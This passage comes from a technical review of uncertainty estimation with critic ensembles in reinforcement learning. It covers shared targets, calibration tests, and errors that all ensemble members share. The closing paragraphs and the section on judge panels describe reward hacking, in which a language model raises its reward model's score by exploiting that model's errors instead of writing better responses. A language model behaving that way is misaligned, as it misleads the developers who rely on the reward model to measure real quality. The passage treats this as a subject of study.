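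To see whether such cases are rare, Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated 1,000 random datasets for linear critics and excluded those on which the estimates could diverge. In 221 runs, the shared rule raised the estimate for at least one state-action pair. The states, actions and rewards were noise, and there were only 25 transitions for 60 weights. Examples are therefore easy to find, but the simulation doesn't show how often they occur in realistic tasks.

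### Walking robots and mazes

Ghasemipour and colleagues then trained neural networks on standard benchmarks, using versions of the program that differed in only two lines of code. On simulated running and hopping robots, four critics with the shared lower confidence bound did worse than a single critic. Four critics with a shared minimum did about as well as four with independent targets. With 64 critics, results with the shared minimum got much worse on 7 of the 12 datasets, while results with independent targets hardly changed.

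The difference was much larger in the maze tasks, where a four-legged robot must walk from one corner to the opposite one. The data consists of walks along arbitrary paths, and the only reward comes near the goal, so information about value has to travel back through many steps. Both shared rules failed completely, with 4 critics and with 64. Independent targets beat the best earlier method on all four of the medium and large maze datasets:

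| Maze dataset | Best earlier method | 4 independent critics | 64 independent critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, "play" | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Larger ensembles helped most in the large mazes. Going from 4 critics to 64 made no noticeable difference on the running and hopping tasks. Ensembles that save computation by sharing much of one network were unreliable in the mazes, where they failed with most settings.

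These results are good evidence that independent targets produce better agents in such tasks, but weaker evidence that the critics' spread is the right size. The best maze settings subtracted four or eight standard deviations from the mean. If the spread were calibrated and the errors normally distributed, the true value would fall more than four standard deviations below the mean only about 3 times in 100,000. If an agent needs so large a deduction, its critics probably agree too much. Most of the best settings also included a second penalty, which directly lowered the estimates for actions unlike those in the data.

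### The lowest of N critics

Many algorithms take their caution from the lowest of N estimates. With two critics, the minimum is below the mean by exactly half the gap between them, which is 2 for estimates of 8 and 12. For independent, normal estimates, An and colleagues' formula gives the average deduction approximately. The exact values are:

| Number of critics | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
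| Standard deviations subtracted | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 3.04 |

But critics trained on the same data are not independent. Suppose each estimate contains an error that all critics share and an individual error, so that any two estimates have a correlation of ρ. Only the individual errors separate the lowest estimate from the mean, so the deduction shrinks to √(1 − ρ) times its size under independence. A correlation of 0.75 halves it, so taking the lowest of ten estimates subtracts 0.77 standard deviations instead of 1.54. Subtracting 1.54 at that correlation would take well over 500 critics.

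If the targets also use the minimum, the deduction repeats at every step. With a discount of 0.99, a deduction of 0.2 in each state adds up to almost 20 over a long future. The shared minimum therefore lowers the value estimates of earlier states, even though it removes the disagreement there.

When critics share a minimum as their target, adding more of them also makes the agent more cautious. Going from 4 critics to 64 gives a better sample of possible estimates, but it raises the deduction from about 1.0 standard deviations to 2.3. This may be why Ghasemipour and colleagues' agents with a shared minimum got worse with more critics. Subtracting a chosen multiple of the standard deviation instead lets the engineer change the ensemble's size and the agent's caution separately.

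### Keeping the critics' slopes apart

The strongest results for the shared minimum come from An and colleagues, who extended a standard two-critic algorithm to N critics. All the critics train towards the same target, which is built from the lowest of their next-state estimates, and the agent learns to choose actions whose lowest estimate is high. On their benchmark, random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Over 18 datasets of walking and running robots, the two-critic version averaged 16.2, the best previous method 73.7, and An and colleagues' method, with enough critics, 84.5.

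They also checked that the minimum penalises the right actions. With ten critics on one of the running datasets, both the standard deviation and the deduction were much larger for random actions than for the actions in the data, throughout training. Shared targets don't prevent this, because they force agreement only on the actions the critics are trained on, and the critics can still extrapolate differently to other actions.

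On the hopping robot, however, the method needed 200 to 500 critics. An and colleagues traced this to the critics' slopes, meaning how each estimate changes as the action changes. Suppose two critics agree that an action in the data is worth 10. If their slopes are 3.0 and 3.2, their estimates for an unfamiliar action half a unit away are 11.5 and 11.6. The minimum is 11.5, so the unfamiliar action looks better than the one in the data. If the slopes are 3 and −3, the estimates are 11.5 and 8.5, and the minimum of 8.5 makes the unfamiliar action look worse.

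With several action dimensions, critics can disagree in most directions and still leave one unguarded. An and colleagues prove this for slopes scaled to length 1. If the cosine similarity between every two slopes is at least 1 − ε, there is a direction in which the variance at distance k is at most

(1/d) × ((N − 1)/N) × k²ε

where d is the number of action dimensions. For three dimensions, ten critics and similarities of at least 0.98, the standard deviation half a unit away is at most 0.04. An agent that searches for high estimates is likely to find such a direction. Adding critics helps because it makes it likelier that at least one slope differs, but this is an expensive way to get variety.

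Their solution adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty is the sum of the cosine similarities between all pairs of the critics' slopes at the actions in the data, divided by N − 1 and multiplied by a weight η. The critics can still assign the same value to those actions, but the penalty pushes their slopes to point in different directions. With the penalty, 50 critics were enough on the hopping tasks, and the average score was 85.2. Compared with 500 critics, training took 30% less time and used about a third of the memory. The main benefit was therefore faster training and lower memory use, except on small datasets. On one robotic-hand task with only 5,000 recorded steps, the score rose from 9.5 to 52.1.

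When An and colleagues rewarded the critics simply for having different values on a walking dataset, the estimates either overflowed or became far too low. At the strongest setting, the standard deviation was only 1.4 times as high for random actions (15.1) as for actions in the data (10.6). With the penalty on slopes, it was almost 9 times as high (10.5 compared with 1.2), and the agent earned about 14 times as much reward.

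The slope penalty makes disagreement a better sign that an action is unfamiliar, but the size of the disagreement depends partly on η. An and colleagues used the agent's score to choose η and the number of critics separately for different tasks. On a few datasets, the best value of η was zero.

### Why engineers still share targets

Sharing targets makes critic variance a worse measure of uncertainty, but it can make learning more stable. If ten next-state estimates have unrelated errors with a standard deviation of 2, the error of their average has a standard deviation of only about 0.6. A critic that uses only its own estimate keeps the full error, which feeds back into its next targets. *UACER* (2025), a method for training agents against an adversary, gives all critics the same target for this reason. It then tries to restore variety by giving the critics different starting weights and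 randomly chosen activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions between a network's layers). Shared targets remain common in methods that learn from a fixed record, such as *GEM* (2026).

Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, tested mixtures of the two approaches on simulated robots that learn by trial and error. Each critic's target combined its own next-state estimate with the minimum over all critics. The table shows average returns over five seeds:

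| Weight on the critic's own estimate | Four-legged robot (Ant) | Two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (shared minimum only) | 14,045 | 4,199 |
| 0.25 | 8,929 | 8,170 |
| 0.5 | 5,375 | 12,311 |
| 0.75 | 4,564 | 13,157 |
| 1 (own estimate only) | −11 | 16,609 |

Fully independent targets worked best for one robot but worst for the other, Ant, where they failed with every seed. Several partly independent settings on Ant gave returns above 20,000 with some seeds and close to zero with others, so their averages were low despite some excellent runs.

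This experiment changes two things at once, because putting more weight on a critic's own estimate also removes the deduction that comes with the minimum. Zhang and colleagues separated the two on a simulated bus line, where an agent decides how long buses wait at stops while passenger numbers and traffic vary at random. They trained ten critics towards either the shared minimum or the shared mean and kept everything else the same. With the minimum, the critics underestimated the true return by 673 on average. With the mean, they overestimated it by only 16, and the agent performed better with every seed. In that task, the underestimation came from the deduction, not from sharing a target. A shared mean can therefore give nearly unbiased estimates even though it passes none of the critics' disagreement into their targets.

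Sharing can also reduce computation. Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build all the critics from one network, with a few extra weights for each, and train them towards the shared minimum. They report top scores on An and colleagues' benchmark with little more computation than a single critic needs. Ghasemipour and colleagues had found a similar design competitive on the running tasks but unreliable in the mazes, so a good score on easier tasks doesn't show whether such critics carry uncertainty over long distances.

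### Passing uncertainty back separately

Two methods from 2026 change how uncertainty enters the targets. The first, from *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026), addresses a problem with taking the minimum across critics separately for each action, which can produce a combination of values that no single critic gives. Suppose one critic estimates the values of two actions as 8 and 12, another estimates them as 12 and 8, and the agent picks each action half the time. The separate minimums are both 8, so the target uses 8, even though both critics give this behaviour an average value of 10. The new method instead uses the worst case over a set of plausible values for all the actions together, which gives 10 here if the set contains only the critics' estimates and mixtures of them.

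Every member of the distribution still has the same target, so Lemma 2 applies. Chenreddy and Delage acknowledge in a footnote that training can shrink the whole distribution to a single point unless something else prevents it, such as early stopping or a prior.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues go further and separate uncertainty from reward. They start from critics with independent targets and a fixed random function g added to each, a device that keeps critics apart where there is no data. The trainable part of such a critic behaves as if its reward were

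r + γg(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

If the real reward is 0, the discount is 0.9, and g is 3 in the next state and −1 in the current one, the trainable part is trained on an effective reward of 0 + 0.9 × 3 − (−1) = 3.7. In principle this is harmless, because the extra terms cancel along any path except for the −g at the start, and adding g to the trainable part's output offsets that. But if the network fits its targets imperfectly, the terms don't cancel exactly, and the errors spread to earlier states.

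Their method therefore splits the critic into three parts. One network learns the average value from the real rewards alone. A second learns to cancel g, and succeeds only on states and actions the agent has visited often. The third passes what remains of g back to earlier states. With a discount factor of 0.9, if the remainder is 2 in an unfamiliar state three steps ahead and zero in between, it adds 0.9³ × 2, or about 1.5, to the uncertainty of the current action. When they evaluated a fixed policy on a simulated balancing task, the method's value estimates were closer to the actual returns than those from ordinary training.

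For exploration, Diaz-Bone and colleagues pass back the absolute size of the remainder, because this gave a stronger and more stable signal. Positive and negative remainders no longer cancel along a path, so four unrelated remainders of size 1 add up to 4, as they did when Ghasemipour and colleagues' shared rule added standard deviations. The total is useful for leading an agent towards unfamiliar places, but it measures how much novelty lies ahead and can be much larger than the likely error in the action's value.

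## How well critic variance tracks critic error

Measuring a critic's error requires the true value of an action, which nobody has outside small test problems, so researchers use substitutes. In a maze they can calculate the best possible value of each position, and in a simulator they can run the agent many times from one state and average the rewards it collects. Some only count how often the agent has visited a state, which measures experience rather than error. Many papers report only the agent's score on its task. This is weak evidence about uncertainty, because engineers can tune an agent to score well even when its uncertainty estimates are too large or too small. For instance, Ghasemipour and colleagues' best maze agents subtracted four or eight standard deviations from the ensemble's average value estimate.

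Whether a critic counts as accurate can depend on which substitute for the true value its estimate is compared with. Suppose an agent would lose 20 points on the shortest route through a maze but currently takes a route that loses 40. A critic that estimates −40 is exactly right about the agent's current behaviour but wrong by 20 about the best possible value.

### Comparisons with known values and simulated returns

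Diaz-Bone and colleagues ran the most direct test, on a simulated cart that must swing a pole upright. They took a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from partway through training and recorded data from it. They then trained critics to estimate the policy's value, either in the ordinary way or with their three-part method, which passes uncertainty back separately from reward. Because the policy stayed fixed, its correct values did too, and they used simulated returns as the reference. They also labelled states as familiar or unfamiliar by how often the policy visited them. The critics' spread identified unfamiliar states better with the three-part method than with ordinary training, and it correlated more closely with errors in the value estimates.

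This is a ranking result, since a correlation ignores the overall size of the spread. Diaz-Bone and colleagues call it better calibration. The test was also easier than real learning, where the policy keeps changing.

In *Query the Agent*, Alverio, Katz and Barbu (2022) compared two kinds of disagreement among three critics, using mazes whose shortest solution they knew. The agent loses a point for every step until it reaches its goal, so the shortest solution gives the best possible value. Each critic estimates value and has a small extra layer that predicts the next state from the critic's internal features. The agent practises reaching places where its uncertainty is high, measured by the standard deviation of either the three value estimates or the three next-state predictions. Over 12 seeds, agents guided by value disagreement needed far more steps to master the mazes than agents guided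 by next-state disagreement.

Alverio and colleagues explain that noise can enter a value estimate through the reward, the next state and the value of the next state, but can enter a next-state prediction in only one way. The reward can't add much noise here, because it is the same at every step before the goal. Their training method suggests another explanation. All three critics train towards one target, the lower of two randomly chosen estimates, so their estimates can converge on a wrong value. The next-state predictions also share a target, but that target is an observation, so agreement among them is better evidence of learning.

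Alverio and colleagues judged both kinds of disagreement by how fast the agent learned, so the comparison doesn't show which one tracks value error more closely. They also used the known values to map the critics' errors, but only for one seed. Those errors were high everywhere at first, fell with training, and stayed larger far from the starting state, where the next-state predictions also disagreed most.

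They also found that adding a little random noise to the uncertainty estimates ruined performance, and concluded that the method depends on very precise estimates. But the agent rescales its uncertainty to run from 0 to 1, and with their published settings it chooses goals only from places that score above about 0.94. The largest noise they tried had a standard deviation of 0.05, nearly the width of that range, so it would scramble the choice of goals however good the estimates were.

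Value ensembles did better in a simpler test. In *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022) recorded random moves on a five-by-five grid and removed every move into one corner. Twenty value functions trained on the remaining data disagreed more about that corner than about the cells they had seen. The test compares disagreement with whether the data included a cell, and only one cell was missing, so it provides little evidence about whether disagreement tracks the size of the error.

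### Does the spread fall with experience?

Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, compared ensembles with three other ways of estimating a critic's uncertainty. They wrote that there was no explicit theoretical or empirical evidence that the uncertainty of critic ensembles concentrates as data accumulates. In their runs on three small control tasks, with five seeds each, the ensembles' uncertainty rose or failed to settle. Uncertainty fell only for an estimator that models how densely the training data covers each input. The ensembles were also poor at telling real states from random noise.

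Van der Vaart and colleagues have since proved that the spread can settle when the policy is fixed, but not that it shrinks as data is added. The ensembles in Charpentier and colleagues' experiments therefore fail the shrinkage test as it stands. However, the test is only appropriate when the quantity being estimated stays the same, and in reinforcement learning it usually changes. For example, if an agent earns a point for every moment it keeps a pole balanced, the true values rise as it improves. If the critics' estimates go from 10 with a standard deviation of 1 to 100 with a standard deviation of 5, the spread has grown fivefold but halved relative to the value. Charpentier and colleagues rescaled each method's uncertainty to run from 0 to 1 over training, so their results show its trend but not its size relative to the values.

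*Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) reports the opposite trend on simulated robots. Disagreement was high early in training and generally fell later, particularly relative to the growing value estimates. This supports the shrinkage test, but the paper's explanation is that the critics became more aligned, and they could also align on a wrong answer.

### Critics that disagree because their policies differ

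In many ensembles, each critic has its own policy and estimates the value of following it. These critics can disagree even when they are all correct. If one policy earns 10 from a certain state and another earns 6, the correct estimates are 10 and 6, and their variance is 4. More data won't remove this variance unless it also changes the policies. Critics can also agree and be wrong, especially just after their policies improve. If two policies that each earned 10 now earn 12, and their critics still estimate 10, the variance is 0 but both estimates are 2 too low.

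In *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration*, Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues (2020) trace a related difficulty to the dependence of every value on future states. The ensemble's spread represents a consistent belief only if the variance at each state equals the variance of the sum of the expected reward and the discounted value that follows. To meet this condition everywhere, the networks must generalise correctly to futures they have never seen. The paper proves that common shortcuts, such as representing uncertainty only in a network's last layer, typically give biased estimates in all but small problems.

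Their alternative is to measure disagreement about a single observed step. For each critic they calculate

r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

which is the gap between the critic's target and its current estimate, and take the standard deviation across critics. Suppose the reward is 0, the discount is 0.99, and two critics value both the current state and the next one at 8 and 12. The results are −0.08 and −0.12, so a disagreement of 4 about value becomes a disagreement of only 0.04 about the step. If the difference of 4 is an arbitrary offset between the critics, removing it is an improvement. But if the future really is that uncertain, the new measure hides most of it. Flennerhag and colleagues therefore use the measure as a bonus reward for each step and train a separate exploring policy to collect it, so that uncertainty further ahead still counts.

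Networks may also fail to keep up with a changing objective. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that in a U-shaped maze, a growing share of their networks' units stopped responding during training, and the agent eventually stopped reaching new places. They kept exploration going by periodically moving the weights of two networks, the exploring policy and the network that passes uncertainty back, part of the way towards new random values. Without these partial resets, the agent can keep pursuing uncertainty it has already resolved.

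### Learning from other members' experience

Agents usually store past experience in a replay buffer, from which all the critics learn. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) studied ensembles of ten agents that take turns playing and share one buffer. Each agent generates a tenth of the data, so about 90% of what it learns from comes from other agents' choices.

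In most of 55 Atari games and three of four simulated robot tasks, individual ensemble members did worse than a single agent trained on the same amount of data. To find out why, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on identical batches of data, with one agent doing 90% of the playing and the other 10%. The one that played less did much worse, by about as much as ensemble members trailed single agents. Since both trained on the same data, the weaker agent must have done worse because so little of that data came from its own choices. This likely matters because an agent that overrates an action normally tries it and discovers the mistake, but a member that rarely plays seldom gets that correction.

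A member may therefore have learned less about its own policy than the size of the buffer suggests. Lin and colleagues didn't compare the critics' spread with their errors, so the study doesn't show whether the spread reveals this problem. They did find that using fewer members, or sharing more layers between them, made the members vote more alike without any extra data.

Ensemble members that learn from the same data can still differ because of their initial weights. In *Continuous Control with Ensemble Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients*, Januszewski, Olko and colleagues (2021) trained five policies, each guided by its own critics, on identical batches. Starting all the policies from the same weights made little difference except on a humanoid robot. Giving them all a single critic severely reduced performance, probably because policies trained on the same estimates become similar. Much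 of the useful variety in behaviour therefore came from the critics' initial weights. This variety helps an agent try different things, whether or not the amount of variety matches how much the data leaves unknown.

### Variance from two critics

Many agents have only two critics. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) uses the gap between the two critics to predict how much separate training runs would differ, and supports this by measuring the correlation between the gap early in training and the disagreement between runs. Across 18 control tasks, making the agent act more randomly wherever the gap was large reduced the divergence between the policies from separate runs by up to a factor of about 100.

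The correlation concerns variation between seeds and is not evidence about error, because all the runs could make the same mistake. *RE-SAC* (Zhang et al., 2026) points out that noise common to both critics does not affect the difference between their estimates.

Two critics also give a very noisy estimate of the variance at any one state. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, prove that for very wide critics with independent random starts, the measured variance follows a scaled chi-squared distribution. From this one can calculate how far it strays from the variance of an unlimited ensemble. The table gives the range that contains the middle 80% of measurements, with the sum of squares divided by the number of critics minus one:

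| Critics | Measured variance as a multiple of the true variance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.016 to 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.11 to 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.46 to 1.6 |
| 35 | 0.70 to 1.3 |

With two critics, one measurement in ten is below 1.6% of the true variance because the two estimates happen to be close. An agent that relies on the gap between critics would treat such a state as well understood. This figure accounts for sampling error but not for errors the critics share.

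### Choosing what to replay

An agent can learn faster if it replays its most informative experiences more often. The standard rule favours those where the critic's estimate is furthest from its target, but this also favours experiences with random rewards, which stay surprising however often the agent replays them. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, replace that distance with a ratio of uncertainties:

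priority = ½ log(1 + E/A)

Here A is the estimated noise variance, and E is the ensemble's disagreement plus the squared distance between its mean estimate and the target. If E is 1, the priority is 0.35 when A is 1 and 0.05 when A is 9.

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues include the distance to the target because disagreement alone can miss errors. If all the members start from the same weights, they will never disagree, however wrong they are. The researchers warn that a shared architecture or learning rule could have a similar effect, by leading members along the same path until they collapse. So in their Atari experiments, each of the ten members learns from a random half of the experiences.

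A test with known answers supports their concern. The agent had to learn the average payoffs of five gambles, which all had a true mean of 2 but had standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.1. The new priority reduced the true error about as well as replaying the gambles whose estimates were furthest from the truth, while the standard rule spent too much time on the noisiest gambles. When the gambles had different true means, combining disagreement with the distance to the target worked better than using disagreement alone. The combined measure is therefore a good way to rank what to learn next, but disagreement should not be relied on by itself.

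These gambles pay out immediately, so their targets contain no estimates of future reward. A critic's targets do contain such estimates, and measuring how far the critic is from a wrong target can't show that the target is wrong. The five critics in the first section were almost exactly on their target of 10, although the true value was 6.

On 57 Atari games, an ensemble with the new rule had a higher median score than an otherwise identical ensemble with the standard rule. This result comes from three seeds, and game scores don't measure how accurate the uncertainty estimates are.

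### Attempts to correct the scale

Zanger and colleagues also derive a formula for the variance of very wide critics that train on their own targets until they converge. Like the earlier formulas for wide networks, it contains no labels or rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would therefore multiply the values and the errors by ten but leave the variance unchanged, so the critics' spread can't match the size of their errors at both reward scales.

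*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) notes that a disagreement of 0.5 may be high in one task and low in another, and tries to correct for this in agents that learn from a fixed dataset. The method sets aside part of the data and measures how far the ensemble's average estimate for each state is from the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. It then divides all disagreements by a high quantile of these gaps. On one hopping dataset, removing this step reduced the score from 59.3 to 16.1. However, that comparison used a single seed, and the full method scored 101.6 on the same dataset over three seeds in the main results, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

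The correction applies one scale to all states, so it can't improve how the spread ranks states within a task. It also measures consistency between successive estimates instead of error in value. If the ensemble overestimates every state by 4 and the discount is 0.99, the gap between successive estimates changes by only 0.04. The method still subtracts a multiple of the uncorrected spread from its targets. Raising that multiple from 0 to 1 in every task reduced the score from 82.5 to 77.4 on a walking dataset but from 58.1 to 13.7 on the hopping dataset. Upadhyay therefore chooses the multiple separately for each task.

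*CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a minimum amount of uncertainty to the disagreement between two critics, because the critics can share an error. This minimum (0.05 in the experiments) keeps the agent from treating close agreement as certainty. In a controlled test with artificial noise, it was large enough even when the critics shared part of the noise. Real critics can have much larger shared errors, and a constant minimum can't show where those errors are.

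### Tasks that need exploration

The clearest successes of critic disagreement come from tasks that random actions rarely solve. Filos and colleagues made a simulated walking task harder by removing all rewards below a threshold, so that an agent has to walk fairly well before it earns anything. They compared agents with and without a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus came from disagreement among either five value functions or the values computed with five learned models of the environment. The table shows average scores out of 1,000 over three runs:

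| Agent | All rewards kept | Rewards below 0.3 removed | Rewards below 0.5 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 1,000 | 570 | 80 |
| Planning, no bonus | 1,000 | 690 | 210 |
| Planning, bonus from value functions | 1,000 | 980 | 280 |
| Planning, bonus from models | 1,000 | 730 | 210 |

With rewards below 0.3 removed, the agent with the value-function bonus nearly solved the task. Planning alone produced some of the improvement over the basic agent, but most of it came with the bonus. In the hardest version, the differences between the planning agents were small enough to be due to chance. Disagreement among value functions worked better here than disagreement among models, so Alverio and colleagues' maze result doesn't hold everywhere.

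Januszewski and colleagues' ensemble also did well on the humanoid robot when rewards came only every ten steps, scoring 3,823 compared with 770 for a single agent. On a four-legged robot with the same delay, it did slightly worse than the single agent (3,611 compared with 4,216). Flennerhag and colleagues report efficient exploration on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and on Deep Sea, a test in which only one sequence of moves leads to the reward. If the sequence has 20 moves with two options each, random play finds it about once in a million attempts.

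Not all such gains come from exploration. Januszewski and colleagues' agent averages the actions of all five policies at test time, which can improve performance even if its uncertainty estimates are poor. Lin and colleagues found that in most of the Atari games where an ensemble beat a single agent, the ensemble's individual members did significantly worse than the single agent. The advantage in those games came mainly from having the members vote. Charpentier and colleagues' ensembles failed the shrinkage test and were poor at recognising noise, yet following one randomly chosen member still gave more stable rewards than the usual method of occasionally acting at random.

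Zanger and colleagues' experiment connects success more closely to the quality of the ranking. An agent on a grid with four doors of different colours must open the one it is told to, and it learns from a record of another agent that plays expertly but always fails in certain situations, such as when the door is on the north wall. Before each attempt, the learning agent can reject some of the door colours, and it then has to attempt one of the others. To score well, it must recognise which tasks would take it beyond what the data covers. Each critic had a fixed random function added to it. The table shows average returns for the smallest and largest grids:

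| How the agent chose which doors to reject | Smallest grid | Largest grid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Unfamiliarity of the first step | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Variance of 3 critics | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Variance of 15 critics | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Variance of 35 critics | 10.58 | 6.53 |

A single-network method that Zanger and colleagues designed to reproduce an ensemble's variance scored 10.54 and 6.72, about the same as 35 critics. Choosing by the unfamiliarity of the first step did worse than choosing at random, because the trouble usually comes later. Critic variance at the start can reflect that later trouble, and larger ensembles measured the variance more reliably. The return is an indirect measure, but these results are good evidence that critic variance can rank tasks by how reliable the agent's plans are. They don't test calibration, because the agent's choice of doors depends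 only on the order of the variances.

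## How a whole ensemble comes to agree on a wrong answer

Critic variance can rank tasks well and still give no sign of an error that all the critics make. As in the five-critic example, a member's expected squared error, leaving out noise in the outcome, has two parts:

expected squared error = (shared error)² + variance

The members' shared error is the gap between the truth and the average answer that this kind of training produces. Disagreement doesn't measure this gap, only the variance around the average. Anything that makes the members more alike without bringing their average closer to the truth will lower disagreement and make the ensemble look better informed than it is. The members may share a design, a misleading pattern in their data, wrong labels or earlier training, and any of these can have this effect.

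### What extra members cannot fix

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the consequences for panels of judges, meaning models that score a language model's responses. Suppose each judge's error is c + u, where c is the same for all judges, u is the judge's own, and the two are independent. For J judges,

error variance of the average score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

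expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) Var(u)

The shared part c doesn't appear in the second formula, and J doesn't reduce it in the first:

| Var(c) | Var(u) | Judges | Error variance of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 3.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 400 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The two panels of four disagree equally, but one has 13 times the error variance of the other. Going from 4 judges to 400 hardly helps the worse panel. Its judges' errors have a correlation ρ of 0.75, and a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would do equally well:

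J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

For four judges this is 1.2.

The scores alone can't show how much error the judges share. If three judges score a response 7, 8 and 9, its true quality could be 8, with errors of −1, 0 and 1, or 5, with errors of 2, 3 and 4. Afrin and Shihab prove that adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Finding the shared error requires outside information, such as true labels, or an assumption about what the errors look like.

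### Ten networks that miss the same curve

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, demonstrate a shared error on a problem with one input, x, between 0 and 1. Below about 0.4, the true curve goes through more than seven cycles and there is very little noise. Above 0.4, the curve changes slowly but the noise is large. They trained an ensemble of ten small networks, each outputting a mean and a noise variance.

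In the region with the cycles, the networks missed the curve together. They disagreed little, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low. They also reported far too much noise, because training sets the noise output to match the remaining errors, whatever their cause:

learned noise variance = (true mean − predicted mean)² + true noise variance

If the prediction is off by 0.5 and the true noise variance is 0.01, the network learns a noise variance of 0.26. The total uncertainty is about right, as it was for the eight networks that all answered 50% in Young's two-region problem, but nearly all of it counts as noise. A typical critic has no noise output, so it would show no uncertainty.

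Jiménez and colleagues blame regularisation, which covers measures such as weight decay and early stopping that keep a network from fitting its examples too closely. Regularisation lowers the variance by making members less sensitive to their particular data, and it raises the shared error by pulling them all towards the same overly smooth function. A lack of data probably contributed too. Given the distribution they sampled from, only about 18 of 100 training examples fall below 0.4, which is too few to trace seven cycles. But that makes the low disagreement more of a problem, because disagreement is supposed to show where data is missing.

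More data reduced both the average bias and the ensemble's standard deviation, but the bias remained larger. With 100 training examples, the bias was 0.147 and the standard deviation was about 0.08. With 500, they were 0.100 and 0.06.

They also argue that ensembles miss part of the variance itself. They drew 20 fresh datasets and trained ten networks on each, which let them split the total variance into a part due to the random seed and a part due to the data. Jain and Bates made a similar split using reweighted versions of a single dataset. An ordinary ensemble trains on only one dataset, so it can't capture the part due to the data.

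For a realistic test, they divided 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate sets and trained five networks on each to predict how long a trip takes. The average total variance was 0.0129, with 0.0096 from differences in random seeds and 0.0033 from differences in training data. An ordinary ensemble trained on one such set had a variance of 0.0083, or 64% of that total.

On the artificial curve with 100 examples, the ensemble's variance was 0.007, while the full variance was 0.041. That comparison is less fair, because the ensemble trained for 250 passes through the data and the reference networks for 500. With 500 examples, both trained for 500 passes, and the ensemble's variance was 0.004 against a full variance of 0.013. Giving each member a random 60% of the examples didn't help, and produced slightly less variance than the ordinary ensemble.

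The paper says that every tested method underestimates the full variance, but its averages contradict this. With 100 examples, two approximate Bayesian methods had variances of 2.1 and 4.2, at least 50 times too high. The claim that current methods are "fundamentally incomplete" is therefore much stronger for the shared error, which comparing members cannot reveal, than for the variance, which methods can overestimate or underestimate.

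### Nine crash models in close agreement

If errors are normally distributed, a band of two standard deviations should contain the true value about 95% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) reports a test run in which an ensemble's band contained the true value 5% of the time.

The task was to predict how a steel bumper beam deforms when it hits a barrier, given the thicknesses of its two parts. Chavare ran 90 conventional simulations, trained ten networks on 85 of them, and tested the networks on the other five. Nine of the networks had average test errors between 2.45% and 2.50%. The tenth trained badly and had an error of 6.69%.

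The test tracked one point on the front of the beam, which moves by about 180 millimetres, over 101 time steps. On the worst run, the band was 2.4 millimetres wide, and the simulated position lay outside it at 95% of the steps. All the networks were off in the same direction. On a second run, the band contained the simulated position at 6% of the steps. On the other three runs, it did so at 65% to 67% of the steps, but mostly because the network that had trained badly widened the band. If nine networks agree exactly and one differs by d, the band is 1.2d wide, so the observed widths of 10 to 11 millimetres correspond to a difference of 8 or 9 millimetres. Without that network, the bands would probably have been narrow on these three runs too.

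Chavare attributes the agreement to the problem having only two smoothly varying inputs, which leads capable networks to nearly the same solution. Smoothing across neighbours had a similar effect on the graph networks that barely disagreed about traffic speeds. The evidence is limited to five runs and one point on the beam, and consecutive time steps are far from independent tests. Many engineers would accept a 2.5% error, but the narrow band would have led them to expect a much smaller one.

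*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with more encouraging results. Five networks learned from more than 3,000 simulated fastback cars to predict air pressure and friction over a car's surface. On new fastbacks, their 95% bands contained the true value at only 68% of points, but multiplying the widths by fixed factors of roughly 3 raised this to 95%. The spread of their predictions also tracked the size of the errors within each car moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The networks must have shared much of their error, but this shared error tended to be large where their individual errors were large, so their disagreement was still informative.

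On estate cars, a body style the networks weren't trained on, the spread ranked the errors within each car about as well as before. But pressure errors were 35% larger than on fastbacks, while the spread was only 11% larger. Tangsali and colleagues also point out that if drag predictions are off by the same amount for every car, no score that varies from car to car can rank that part of the error.

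### Features that every member likes

The best measurements of the other causes come from research on language models. To teach a language model what people want, developers often train a reward model on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. The reward model then scores new responses, and the developers train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Like a critic, the reward model supplies a learned estimate for something else to maximise. Reward hacking is when the language model raises the score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of writing better responses.

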